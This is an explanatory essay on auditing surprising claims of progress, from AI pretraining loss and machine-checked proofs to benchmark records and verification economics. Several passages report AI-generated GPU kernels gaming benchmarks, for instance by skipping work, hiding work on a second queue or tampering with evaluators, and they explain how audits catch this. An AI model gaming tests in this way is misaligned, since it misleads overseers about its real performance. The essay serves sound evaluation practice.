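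AlexNet, whose success led many researchers to adopt deep learning, looks even less like a discontinuity by this method. It won the 2012 ImageNet contest, in which programs label photographs, with an error rate of about 16%. The winning rates had been about 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011. AI Impacts found that this put AlexNet well under 10 years ahead of the trend, although two earlier contests are too few to establish a trend reliably. So a result can transform a field without being a large jump by AI Impacts' standard.

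### Why a machine-checked proof is harder to exploit

On 23 November 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem in theoretical computer science that had been open since the late 1970s. It is an algebraic counterpart of the P ≠ NP problem and concerns two ways of combining the numbers in a square table. For a table with rows (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*), the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. With 20 rows, both definitions involve about 2.4 billion billion products, but the determinant has a shortcut that takes a few thousand steps. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, because the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the table's size.

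Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. A small core program verifies that every step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. The check doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, how many attempts failed before it or how surprising the conclusion is.

A benchmark score gives much weaker assurance, because the tests cover only some of the cases. The ReLU program with a 374-fold speedup passed KernelBench's tests, but it would have failed if KernelBench had required a proof of correctness for every input. More search also does less harm when the checker is reliable, because the ceiling Stroebl and colleagues found for repeated attempts exists only where wrong answers can pass.

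A faulty definition of the permanent could still turn a hard theorem into an easy one, and Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. Someone could also exploit a bug in Lean's core program or add an unjustified axiom, though Lean can list the axioms a proof uses. But a reader can check the statement and its definitions without following the whole proof, whereas a benchmark's loophole may be anywhere in its software. It is even less likely that two separate companies both misstated the theorem, provided that each wrote its own definitions.

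### The 2026 fall in pretraining loss

A different kind of jump appeared in data that OpenAI published the day before the VP ≠ VNP proofs. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (word fragment) in an enormous body of text, a stage known as pretraining. They can measure the result by its loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N)

Here p₁ to p_N are the probabilities the model gave to the N tokens that actually came next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example of showing the model "I really like" and looking up the probability it gave to "chocolate". A lower loss means better predictions.

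*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of code from the company's own software, which it had kept out of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. The typical probability that a model gives to the correct token rises by about 2% a year at the old rate and about 17% a year at the new one.

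By AI Impacts' method, this is not even a substantial jump. At the new rate, the loss falls by about 0.117 in nine months. The same drop would have taken a little over five years at the old rate, so the trend is less than five years ahead of schedule. But AI Impacts found sharp changes in the rate of progress in 15 of its 38 trends, and in 14 of those 15, at least one change coincided with a jump. A lasting change in the rate would eventually matter far more than a single five-year jump.

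The acceleration could be partly a measurement error. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but he notes that OpenAI admits it has little held-out data. The code also comes from a single company. If newer models had trained on more of that company's other code, they would predict this sample better without having improved as much on code in general.

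Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI's models divide text into tokens. The change came in 2024, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, so it can't have caused a break in 2026, but it could make the break look sharper. Longer tokens are harder to predict, which raises the loss per token and hides some of the earlier progress. If the change added 0.05 (an invented figure) to the loss of every later model, the true decline up to February 2026 would be about 0.12 instead of 0.07, and the acceleration would be roughly fourfold instead of sevenfold.

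The trend also depends on which models the chart includes. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-4.5, an unusually large model from early 2025, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out in 2026. A chart of records alone would therefore have a steeper line before 2026 and probably a smaller break.

Another explanation is that the fall is real but doesn't mark a new rate of progress. In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of research and spare computing power would then have produced gains at about the same time. As evidence, gw cites OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from around March 2026 as the result of two years of research. gw doesn't claim to know that this explanation is right, but criticises METR for leaving it out.

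This would resemble the transatlantic flight, in which progress had built up before it could count. It also fits Mowshowitz's observation that pretraining loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. If this explanation is correct, loss should fall more slowly again once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Thirteen models are rather few for estimating two slopes and the date of a break, but a few more would probably be enough to tell.

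Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news article, reports that two other measures of AI capability, the ECI and MCI indices, stayed on trend. METR's researchers hypothesize that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs.

The measures can also disagree in the other direction. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which pretraining loss does not capture. So accurate loss data can still be a poor guide to how quickly the finished models are improving.

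### What flagging low ozone readings delayed

People who warn against dismissing outliers often cite the hole in the ozone layer. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about 40% since the mid-1970s. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone over Antarctica since 1978. In the popular version of the story, its software threw out the low readings as errors, and NASA missed the hole for years.

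NASA scientists who worked on the data dispute this. By their account, the software flagged readings below 180 Dobson units (the world average is about 300) as suspect but did not delete them. In 1984 they noticed many flagged readings over Antarctica from the previous October. A ground instrument at the South Pole had shown about 300 units, so they suspected the satellite, but the ground readings later turned out to be wrong. When the British paper appeared, the NASA team had already submitted a summary of its findings for a conference that August.

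If this account is right, the flag did not hide the hole for years, though it may have made the low readings easier to put aside. The faulty instrument at the South Pole probably contributed more to the delay, by casting doubt on a true result. In the case of OPERA's neutrinos, a second instrument had instead exposed a false result. The British team was also cautious, replacing its ageing instrument and collecting several more seasons of data before publishing.

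Because NASA had kept the suspect readings, its scientists could soon confirm the discovery and show that the ozone hole covered most of Antarctica. If the software had really deleted them, nobody could have reconstructed the hole's early growth from satellite data. Governments agreed in 1987 to limit the chemicals responsible, so a delay of about a year was not trivial, but it was much shorter than the popular version implies.

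### A record that reviewers turned down

In early 2012, some months before AlexNet's victory, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper by Clément Farabet, Yann LeCun and colleagues. Their program, a convolutional network like AlexNet, labelled every part of a photograph as sky, road, building and so on. LeCun wrote in a protest letter to the organisers that it had beaten all published results on three standard datasets and ran about ten times faster than its rivals. He also complained that the reviewers had criticised the program for learning which visual features to use, when most researchers designed them by hand.

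This is only LeCun's side of the dispute, and the reviewers seem to have objected to the method more than they doubted the numbers. But the numbers were real, and the approach soon became dominant in the field. The rejection did little harm, because another conference accepted the paper within months and the ImageNet result that autumn was hard to ignore.

### The cost of each mistake

Someone who has to accept or dismiss a claim without further checks can make two mistakes. Let *F* be the cost of accepting a spurious gain and *M* the cost of dismissing a genuine one. If the probability that the gain is spurious is *s*, dismissing the claim is the better choice only when

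s > M / (M + F)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, so dismissal is justified if most such claims are spurious. If missing a real advance is nine times as bad, dismissal makes sense only above 90%. In the earlier example with heavy-tailed genuine gains, a claimed gain of 1,000% had an 85% chance of being spurious, so it should be dismissed under the first threshold but not under the second.

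Whether it is worse to believe a false claim or dismiss a true one depends on the field and on how people use the result. A doctor who believes a false claim about a drug may harm patients. A company that installs a faulty GPU program may corrupt its results without noticing, while one that dismisses a genuine speedup loses some computing time until somebody tries again. Dismissal can lead to much greater losses when a few outliers provide most of the total gain, as in the experiments at Bing. AI Impacts found that large, robust jumps accounted for an average of 14% of all progress in its trends, and 38% in the trends that had at least one. Those figures overstate what a sceptic would lose, however, because somebody usually makes a dismissed advance again. Several teams were competing to fly the Atlantic in 1919, so another would soon have succeeded if Alcock and Brown had not.

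Dismissing a large jump carries different risks when the jump is in an AI system's abilities, because the system has those abilities whether or not anyone believes the measurement. If a developer dismisses a real jump in hacking skill as a quirk of the test, it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. A false alarm leads to unnecessary precautions and a delayed release. This will often do less harm, but the harm isn't negligible, and each false alarm makes people less likely to act on the next alarm.

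*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes Pachocki's proposal that developers use pretraining loss and other measurements to set common limits on their models. They would not cross a limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. If the fall in OpenAI's loss is partly an artefact, developers might reach a limit sooner than their models' real abilities warrant. If it is genuine and they dismiss it, they may have much less time to prepare than the old trend suggested. Anyone can download a suspicious GPU program and run it again, but only OpenAI can repeat its loss measurements. The loss curve Kaplan has published is only a partial check because it describes Anthropic's models.

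## Audit practice: checking the largest gains first

Auditors can usually check a claimed gain they doubt before accepting or dismissing it. But checks take time, and a search can produce thousands of candidates, so auditors need a rule for choosing which to examine.

### What an audit is worth

Suppose a laboratory will accept a claimed gain of size *x* unless an audit finds a fault. The audit helps only if the gain is spurious, so its value is roughly

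P(spurious given x) × L(x) − c

L(x) is the loss from accepting a spurious gain of size x, and *c* is the cost of the check. If audits find only four out of five faults, the first term falls by a fifth.

The probability P that a claimed gain is spurious and the loss L if it is both tend to rise with the size of the gain, *x*. In the earlier Lomax example, a claimed gain of 20% has a 2.2% chance of being spurious, and a claimed gain of 100% has a 16% chance. If the loss is proportional to the claimed gain, auditing the larger one is worth about 36 times as much, before subtracting the cost of the check. The argument is weaker on an exam marked out of 100, where false gains are about as large as real ones.

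Audits are most valuable for gains that are large but still believable, so the largest gain isn't always the best one to audit. If a gain is almost certainly spurious, the laboratory would dismiss it anyway, and an audit would help only in the unlikely case that the gain is real. If M(x) is the loss from dismissing a genuine gain, the audit is worth the smaller of P × L and (1 − P) × M, minus *c*. Ishibashi and colleagues, for example, automatically discarded the circle-packing scores above ten billion, which needed no audit.

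Statistical offices use a similar rule, called selective editing, to check survey returns. As *Streamlining business functions in official statistical production with Machine Learning* (2025) explains, staff score each answer by how much an error in it would probably distort the published estimates. They combine each respondent's scores and re-examine only those respondents above a threshold. Staff would call a large company that added three zeros to its turnover, but probably not a corner shop that made a small error. The paper notes that selective editing has no accepted theory and that the name covers several different methods.

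### Ten results and three audits

Each invented program below has a claimed speedup on a different problem, and the hardware sets an upper limit on each speedup.

| Program | Claimed speedup | Largest possible speedup | Claim as a share of the limit | Truth |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12 | 40 | 30% | Genuine |
| B | 9 | 6 | 150% | Spurious |
| C | 7 | 10 | 70% | Spurious |
| D | 5 | 20 | 25% | Genuine |
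| E | 4 | 3 | 133% | Spurious |
| F | 3 | 6 | 50% | Genuine |
| G | 2.5 | 10 | 25% | Genuine |
| H | 2 | 2.2 | 91% | Genuine |
| I | 1.5 | 5 | 30% | Spurious |
| J | 1.2 | 2 | 60% | Genuine |

Let the loss from accepting a spurious program be its claimed speedup minus 1. The four spurious programs would then cost 17.5 in total. With a budget for three audits, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Programs audited | Spurious programs caught | Loss prevented |
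| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At random | Any three | 1.2 on average | 5.25 on average (30%) |
| Largest claims first | A, B, C | 2 | 14 (80%) |
| Largest share of the limit first | B, E, H | 2 | 11 (63%) |
| Reject claims above the limit, then audit the largest | A, C, D | 3 | 17 (97%) |

The last rule does best because comparing a claim with a limit takes almost no effort. Claims B and E are impossible, so rejecting them leaves all three audits for claims that could be true.

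Auditing by size works well here because two of the three largest claims are spurious. In a field where faults mostly produce modest gains, it could do worse than auditing at random. Lin and colleagues found almost no correlation between a program's speedup and its distance from the hardware's limit, so the choice between the second and third rules would often change which programs are audited.

### Comparison with a hard limit

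In the notes for KernelBench v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab works out a limit for multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices of 16-bit numbers on an H100, an Nvidia chip. Engineers call such a limit the speed of light for the problem. It takes two steps:

- Arithmetic. The multiplication needs 2 × 4,096³ operations, or about 137 billion. The chip can do at most about 990 trillion a second, so this takes at least 0.138 milliseconds.
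- Memory. The chip has to read two matrices and write one, which is about 96 megabytes. At 3.35 terabytes a second, this takes at least 0.029 milliseconds.

The chip can calculate and move data at the same time, so the limit is the larger of the two figures, 0.138 milliseconds. If a program's reported time is shorter, something is wrong. The calculation assumes the chip works perfectly and starts instantly, so the lab advises examining even a program that only just reaches the limit more closely.

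This limit assumes the standard method of multiplying matrices, so a method with fewer multiplications, such as Strassen's, could in principle go slightly below it. Lin and colleagues calculate limits automatically for all 235 problems in SOL-ExecBench, using the dimensions of the inputs but not their values. A program that takes advantage of repeated values could therefore beat the limit without cheating. Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as an "audit signal" and examine both the program and the limit.

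Other fields have limits of their own. Manoj, Aiyer and colleagues (2026), in *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value*, list them for databases that AI models compile from published papers. For a battery material, the largest possible capacity in milliamp-hours per gram is

Q = nF / (3.6 M)

where *n* is the number of electrons each formula unit of the material can release, *F* is 96,485 coulombs per mole and *M* is the mass of a mole in grams. Lithium iron phosphate, a common battery material, releases one electron and has an *M* of about 158, so it can't store more than about 170. A higher figure means that someone divided by the wrong mass or named the wrong material.

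Manoj and colleagues point out that a physical limit can expose a wrong value even if only one paper has reported it, whereas checks that compare several reports cannot. This makes limits especially useful for checking new records, which at first have only one report.

Auditors also have to choose the right limit, or they may reject a genuine record. Theory caps ordinary solar cells, which have a single light-absorbing junction, at an efficiency of 33.7%. In July 2026 the Chinese company LONGi presented a record cell with a certified efficiency of 35.5%. That cell has two layers of different materials, and pv Europe's *LONGi lifts silicon-perovskite tandem cell efficiency to 35.5 percent* (2026) gives the limit for that design as 43%.

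### What the other checks rule out

A claim within the limit may still be spurious, like program C. Four further checks each rule out different faults:

| Check | What it rules out | What can still get through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent re-measurement | Luck, and faults in the first instrument | Faults that both measurements share |
| Unseen inputs | Stored answers and shortcuts that work only on the test data | Timer faults and unfair baselines |
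| A fair baseline | Gains over a slow or badly configured competitor | Exploits and instrument faults |
| Reading the artefact | Skipped work and tampering with the evaluator | Luck, and anything the reader misses |

Running the quickest checks first usually saves time. Suppose that comparing a program with a limit takes one minute and exposes 20% of the programs, while reading the code takes an hour and exposes half. If the two checks are independent, starting with the limit takes 49 minutes per program on average, and starting with the code takes 60.5.

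The artefact to check can be a document instead of a program. Manoj and colleagues built a database of how strongly crystals bend light under an applied voltage. Their software recorded a value of 110 for cadmium telluride. The team traced the entry to its source paper, which gives 15.5, and found that "110" was the direction along which the researchers had cut the crystal.

Auditors can partly automate code reading. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* used an AI judge along with software that traces which parts of a program can run, which helps catch custom kernels that the program never uses. But some programs submitted to SOL-ExecBench contained precompiled machine code disguised as text, which a reader of the source code can't follow.

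The Stanford lab expects new exploits to appear even after developers fix the known ones. It writes that, whatever automatic checks people use, "we strongly recommend carefully inspecting any outputs that achieve high scores". Lin and colleagues follow a similar rule. People review only the fastest submissions, since those might become a new baseline.

### The economics of checking the highest report

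Economists have studied a related problem, in which the people making claims know the truth and can lie. *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979) considers a borrower whose income others can see only through a costly audit. Repayments can't depend on unaudited income, because the borrower would report whichever income led to the smallest payment. Under Townsend's assumptions, the best contract is an ordinary debt, in which the borrower owes a fixed sum and is audited only after reporting an income below a certain level and defaulting.

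Similarly, an insurer investigates customers who claim a loss and leaves the others alone. In both cases, the reports worth checking are the ones that benefit the person making them. Those are low figures from a borrower and high figures from someone claiming a record.

*Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) studies a case closer to records. An organiser has one prize, such as a grant, and wants to give it to the claimant who would make the best use of it. Every claimant wants the prize, and each claimant alone knows how valuable their own project would be. The organiser can check any claim at a cost.

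They proved that the best rule has a favoured claimant and a threshold. If every other claimant's report, minus the cost of checking it, is below the threshold, the favoured claimant gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the organiser checks only the report that is highest after subtracting the cost of checking, and awards the prize if the check confirms it. One check deters everyone because another claimant's false report can win only by being the highest, which the organiser always checks. Erlanson and Kleiner (2019), in *A Note on Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, later gave a simpler proof that a threshold rule is best.

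If all claimants are alike, the threshold corresponds to a report of t\*, which solves

average of t = average of max(t, t\*) − c

where *t* is a project's true value and *c* is the cost of a check. Suppose there are ten claimants and values are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 100. If a check costs 2, t\* is 20, and at least one of the other nine claimants will almost certainly report more than that. If a check costs 32, t\* is 80, and the organiser skips the check about 13% of the time.

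The proof assumes a single prize, no payments, perfect checks and claimants whose values are independent. Ben-Porath and colleagues show that the rule remains nearly optimal if checks are slightly unreliable. If the organiser can also fine a liar as much as the prize is worth, checking half the time is enough.

In one extension, the organiser can keep the prize, which resembles leaving a record standing. If the organiser values the prize highly enough, they keep it unless a report exceeds that value by more than the cost of a check. In that case, they check only the highest report.

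Favouring the highest claim can be a mistake when penalties are weak. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, assume that a winner who lied faces only a limited penalty. With many claimants, the best rule shortlists everyone above a threshold and some of those below it, then picks the winner at random from the shortlist. This is because an honest claimant with many rivals has little chance of winning and so little to lose by exaggerating.

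These results apply best to deliberate exaggeration. A laboratory misled by a loose cable believes its own claim, so the prospect of an audit can't deter it. In Ben-Porath and colleagues' model, nobody lies under the best rule, so the single check always confirms the claim, but a real auditor who finds that the top result is false has to check the next one.

### Checks as a condition of entry

Some bodies refuse to list a record until an outsider has confirmed it. *Solar Cell Efficiency Tables (Version 66)*, by Green, Dunlop and colleagues, lists the highest solar cell efficiencies. The tables have appeared every six months since 1993 and include a cell only if a recognised test centre has independently measured it. The European Solar Test Installation certified LONGi's cell, for example. In athletics, the governing body accepts a sprint record only with a legal wind reading and a drug test.

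Requiring certificates only for results near the top is a form of size-first auditing. Every new entry faces the same check, whoever submits it, and nobody has to accuse a rival. This avoids the uneven scrutiny that makes cheating on AI leaderboards hard to count. After the dispute over OB-1's time limits, the Terminal-Bench team moved in this direction by writing a checklist for approving submissions and planning an optional extra validation.

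A rule for accepting records won't catch an error if the check relies on the faulty instrument. Florence Griffith-Joyner's 100-metre time of 10.49 seconds met the wind rule because of a reading from a wind gauge that people later doubted.

### Modest exploits

Auditors who look only at large gains will miss small exploits, including the two worth 10% and 2% that Zhang and colleagues found among programs that had passed stricter tests. Small false gains can also add up. If a team accepts twenty changes that each claim a 2% speedup, it will expect the program to run 49% faster. If half the changes do nothing, it will run only 22% faster.

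The team can catch this by occasionally timing the whole program against the original version. The twenty small claims then become one claim of 49%, which is large enough to justify an audit.

Auditing a large gain can also expose faults behind smaller ones, because many programs may exploit the same fault. Anyone who found the second-queue trick in one very fast CUDA-L1 program, for example, would have known to look for it in the others. After finding exploits behind its largest speedups, *Agentic Kernel Optimization* added rules against them to every agent's instructions.

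Neither remedy helps with errors that make a result look ordinary or too small. When Manoj and colleagues audited their own database, they found eleven correct numbers under the wrong label and four values that were ten times too small. Starting with the largest values would have given them no particular reason to check these entries.

### Gains kept just below the threshold

If everyone knows that audits begin at a fivefold speedup, a dishonest developer can claim a speedup of 4.9 instead. The threshold still limits the damage, since a false claim of 4.9 is less harmful than a false claim of 300. But a fixed threshold is then a poor guide to which results are safe.

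Auditors can respond by making checks unpredictable. Townsend had already shown that random audits can do better than his own fixed rule, because a moderate chance of being caught can deter lying at a lower cost. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, combine randomness with size. Their example is a home exam in which students report their own scores, from 0 to 1, and the teacher can retest a few of them. Students who report a score *t* of at most γ receive γ without a retest. The teacher retests the others with probability

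q = (t − γ) / (t + ξ)

A student caught lying receives −ξ. A lie above γ earns γ on average, however large it is, and honest students always receive at least γ, so nobody gains by lying. If γ is 0.5 and students caught lying receive zero, the teacher retests 17% of students who report 0.6 and 50% of those who report 1. If students caught lying receive −1, the teacher retests only 25% of those who report 1.

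The probability of a retest starts at zero and rises smoothly, so students face no sudden jump in risk to avoid. Meir and colleagues prove that no other rule meeting their conditions can have both fewer retests and less inflated grades. The main conditions are that honesty must always be a best choice and that honest students never receive less than their true score. The drawback is that all students below γ get the same grade. The proof also assumes perfect retests. For noisy retests, Meir and colleagues could offer good rules but not optimal ones.

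### Asymmetric scrutiny

Checking only surprising results can bias the final set of results. Suppose a laboratory tests many changes that do nothing, and its measurements have bell-shaped errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. It repeats any test that shows a gain above 10 points and keeps the second result, but it accepts all other results. The average result is then −2.4 points instead of zero, even though every measurement was unbiased.

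A similar bias arises when auditors stop as soon as a result looks normal. In the OPERA experiment, correcting the loose fibre connector alone would have left the neutrinos about 12 nanoseconds behind light. The measurement had an uncertainty of about 10 nanoseconds, so that result could easily have passed as normal, and a less careful team might never have found the second fault.

The best protection is to decide in advance what will trigger a check and to treat surprisingly bad results the same way as surprisingly good ones. On Terminal-Bench, for example, defective tasks lowered scores far more than they raised them, so an audit only for inflated scores would have missed most of the problem.

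Auditors should also keep the values they reject. Manoj and colleagues warn that a model trained on ordinary materials can't distinguish an error from a truly exceptional material, which is what researchers looking for better materials hope to find. They therefore use such a model to decide which values to review, never to delete any. In their latest run, the software accepted 414 of 816 values, held 215 for review and rejected 187. It recorded a reason for each value it held or rejected, and someone can reverse those decisions later.

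### The cost of delay

Heavy scrutiny can also delay real advances, but often only briefly. The agent OB-1, for example, was back in first place one day after the Terminal-Bench team announced that it had removed OB-1's score. A demanding check can even speed up acceptance, as when AlphaFold 2 helped solve a previously unknown protein structure.

Delays matter more when a check takes months or only one laboratory can do it. In such cases it makes sense to publish the result marked as unconfirmed, so that others can start testing it without relying on it.

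Permanent restrictions may do more harm than delays. Lin and colleagues banned programs on SOL-ExecBench from using more than one queue, to stop them from hiding work. They acknowledge that the ban also rules out some legitimate techniques, but they expect the loss to be small for the kind of programs they test.

### Random audits as a complement

Some of the audit budget should go to results chosen at random. These audits will usually catch less than audits of the largest gains, but they can reveal unexpected kinds of fault and deter small-scale cheating. If 5% of results contain an exploit that auditors can recognise, sixty random audits have about a 95% chance of finding at least one.

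Random audits also measure the overall fault rate, *b* in the odds formula. An auditor who examines only the largest gains can't tell whether they are spurious more often than modest ones. Auditing a few random results from each size band would show whether they are, and therefore whether auditing by size is worthwhile in that field.

### Measured evidence

Manoj and colleagues come close to measuring how well size-first auditing works. They built a benchmark of material properties in which they knew every error, and 89% of the twenty largest values were wrong. Auditing those twenty would have found about 18 errors, whereas twenty random audits would have found about five if a quarter of all values had been wrong (an invented figure). The 89% depends on the kinds of error in the benchmark, because misplaced decimal points produce far more extreme values than swapped labels do.

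Manoj and colleagues recommend ordering reviews of their own work by suspicion instead of size. They test each value against physical laws, other papers and a model's prediction. For each test, they divide the value's deviation by the deviation that would trigger a review. The value's suspicion score is the largest of the three ratios. They expect reviewing the highest scores first to reduce an audit of ten thousand records to a few hundred.

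On real data, the software accepted 112 records, 30 of which were defective. Simple checks that needed no reference values caught 21 of the 30, but 13 of those were wrong whatever the true value was. The checks caught only 8 of the 17 errors that showed up in a comparison with the correct values.

These figures don't show whether auditing by size finds more than auditing by suspicion or by distance from a limit. Testing that would require applying each rule to the same results with the same budget, then comparing how many faults each rule found and how much loss it prevented. Lin and colleagues could do this with the submissions to SOL-ExecBench, once they had timed the rejected ones.
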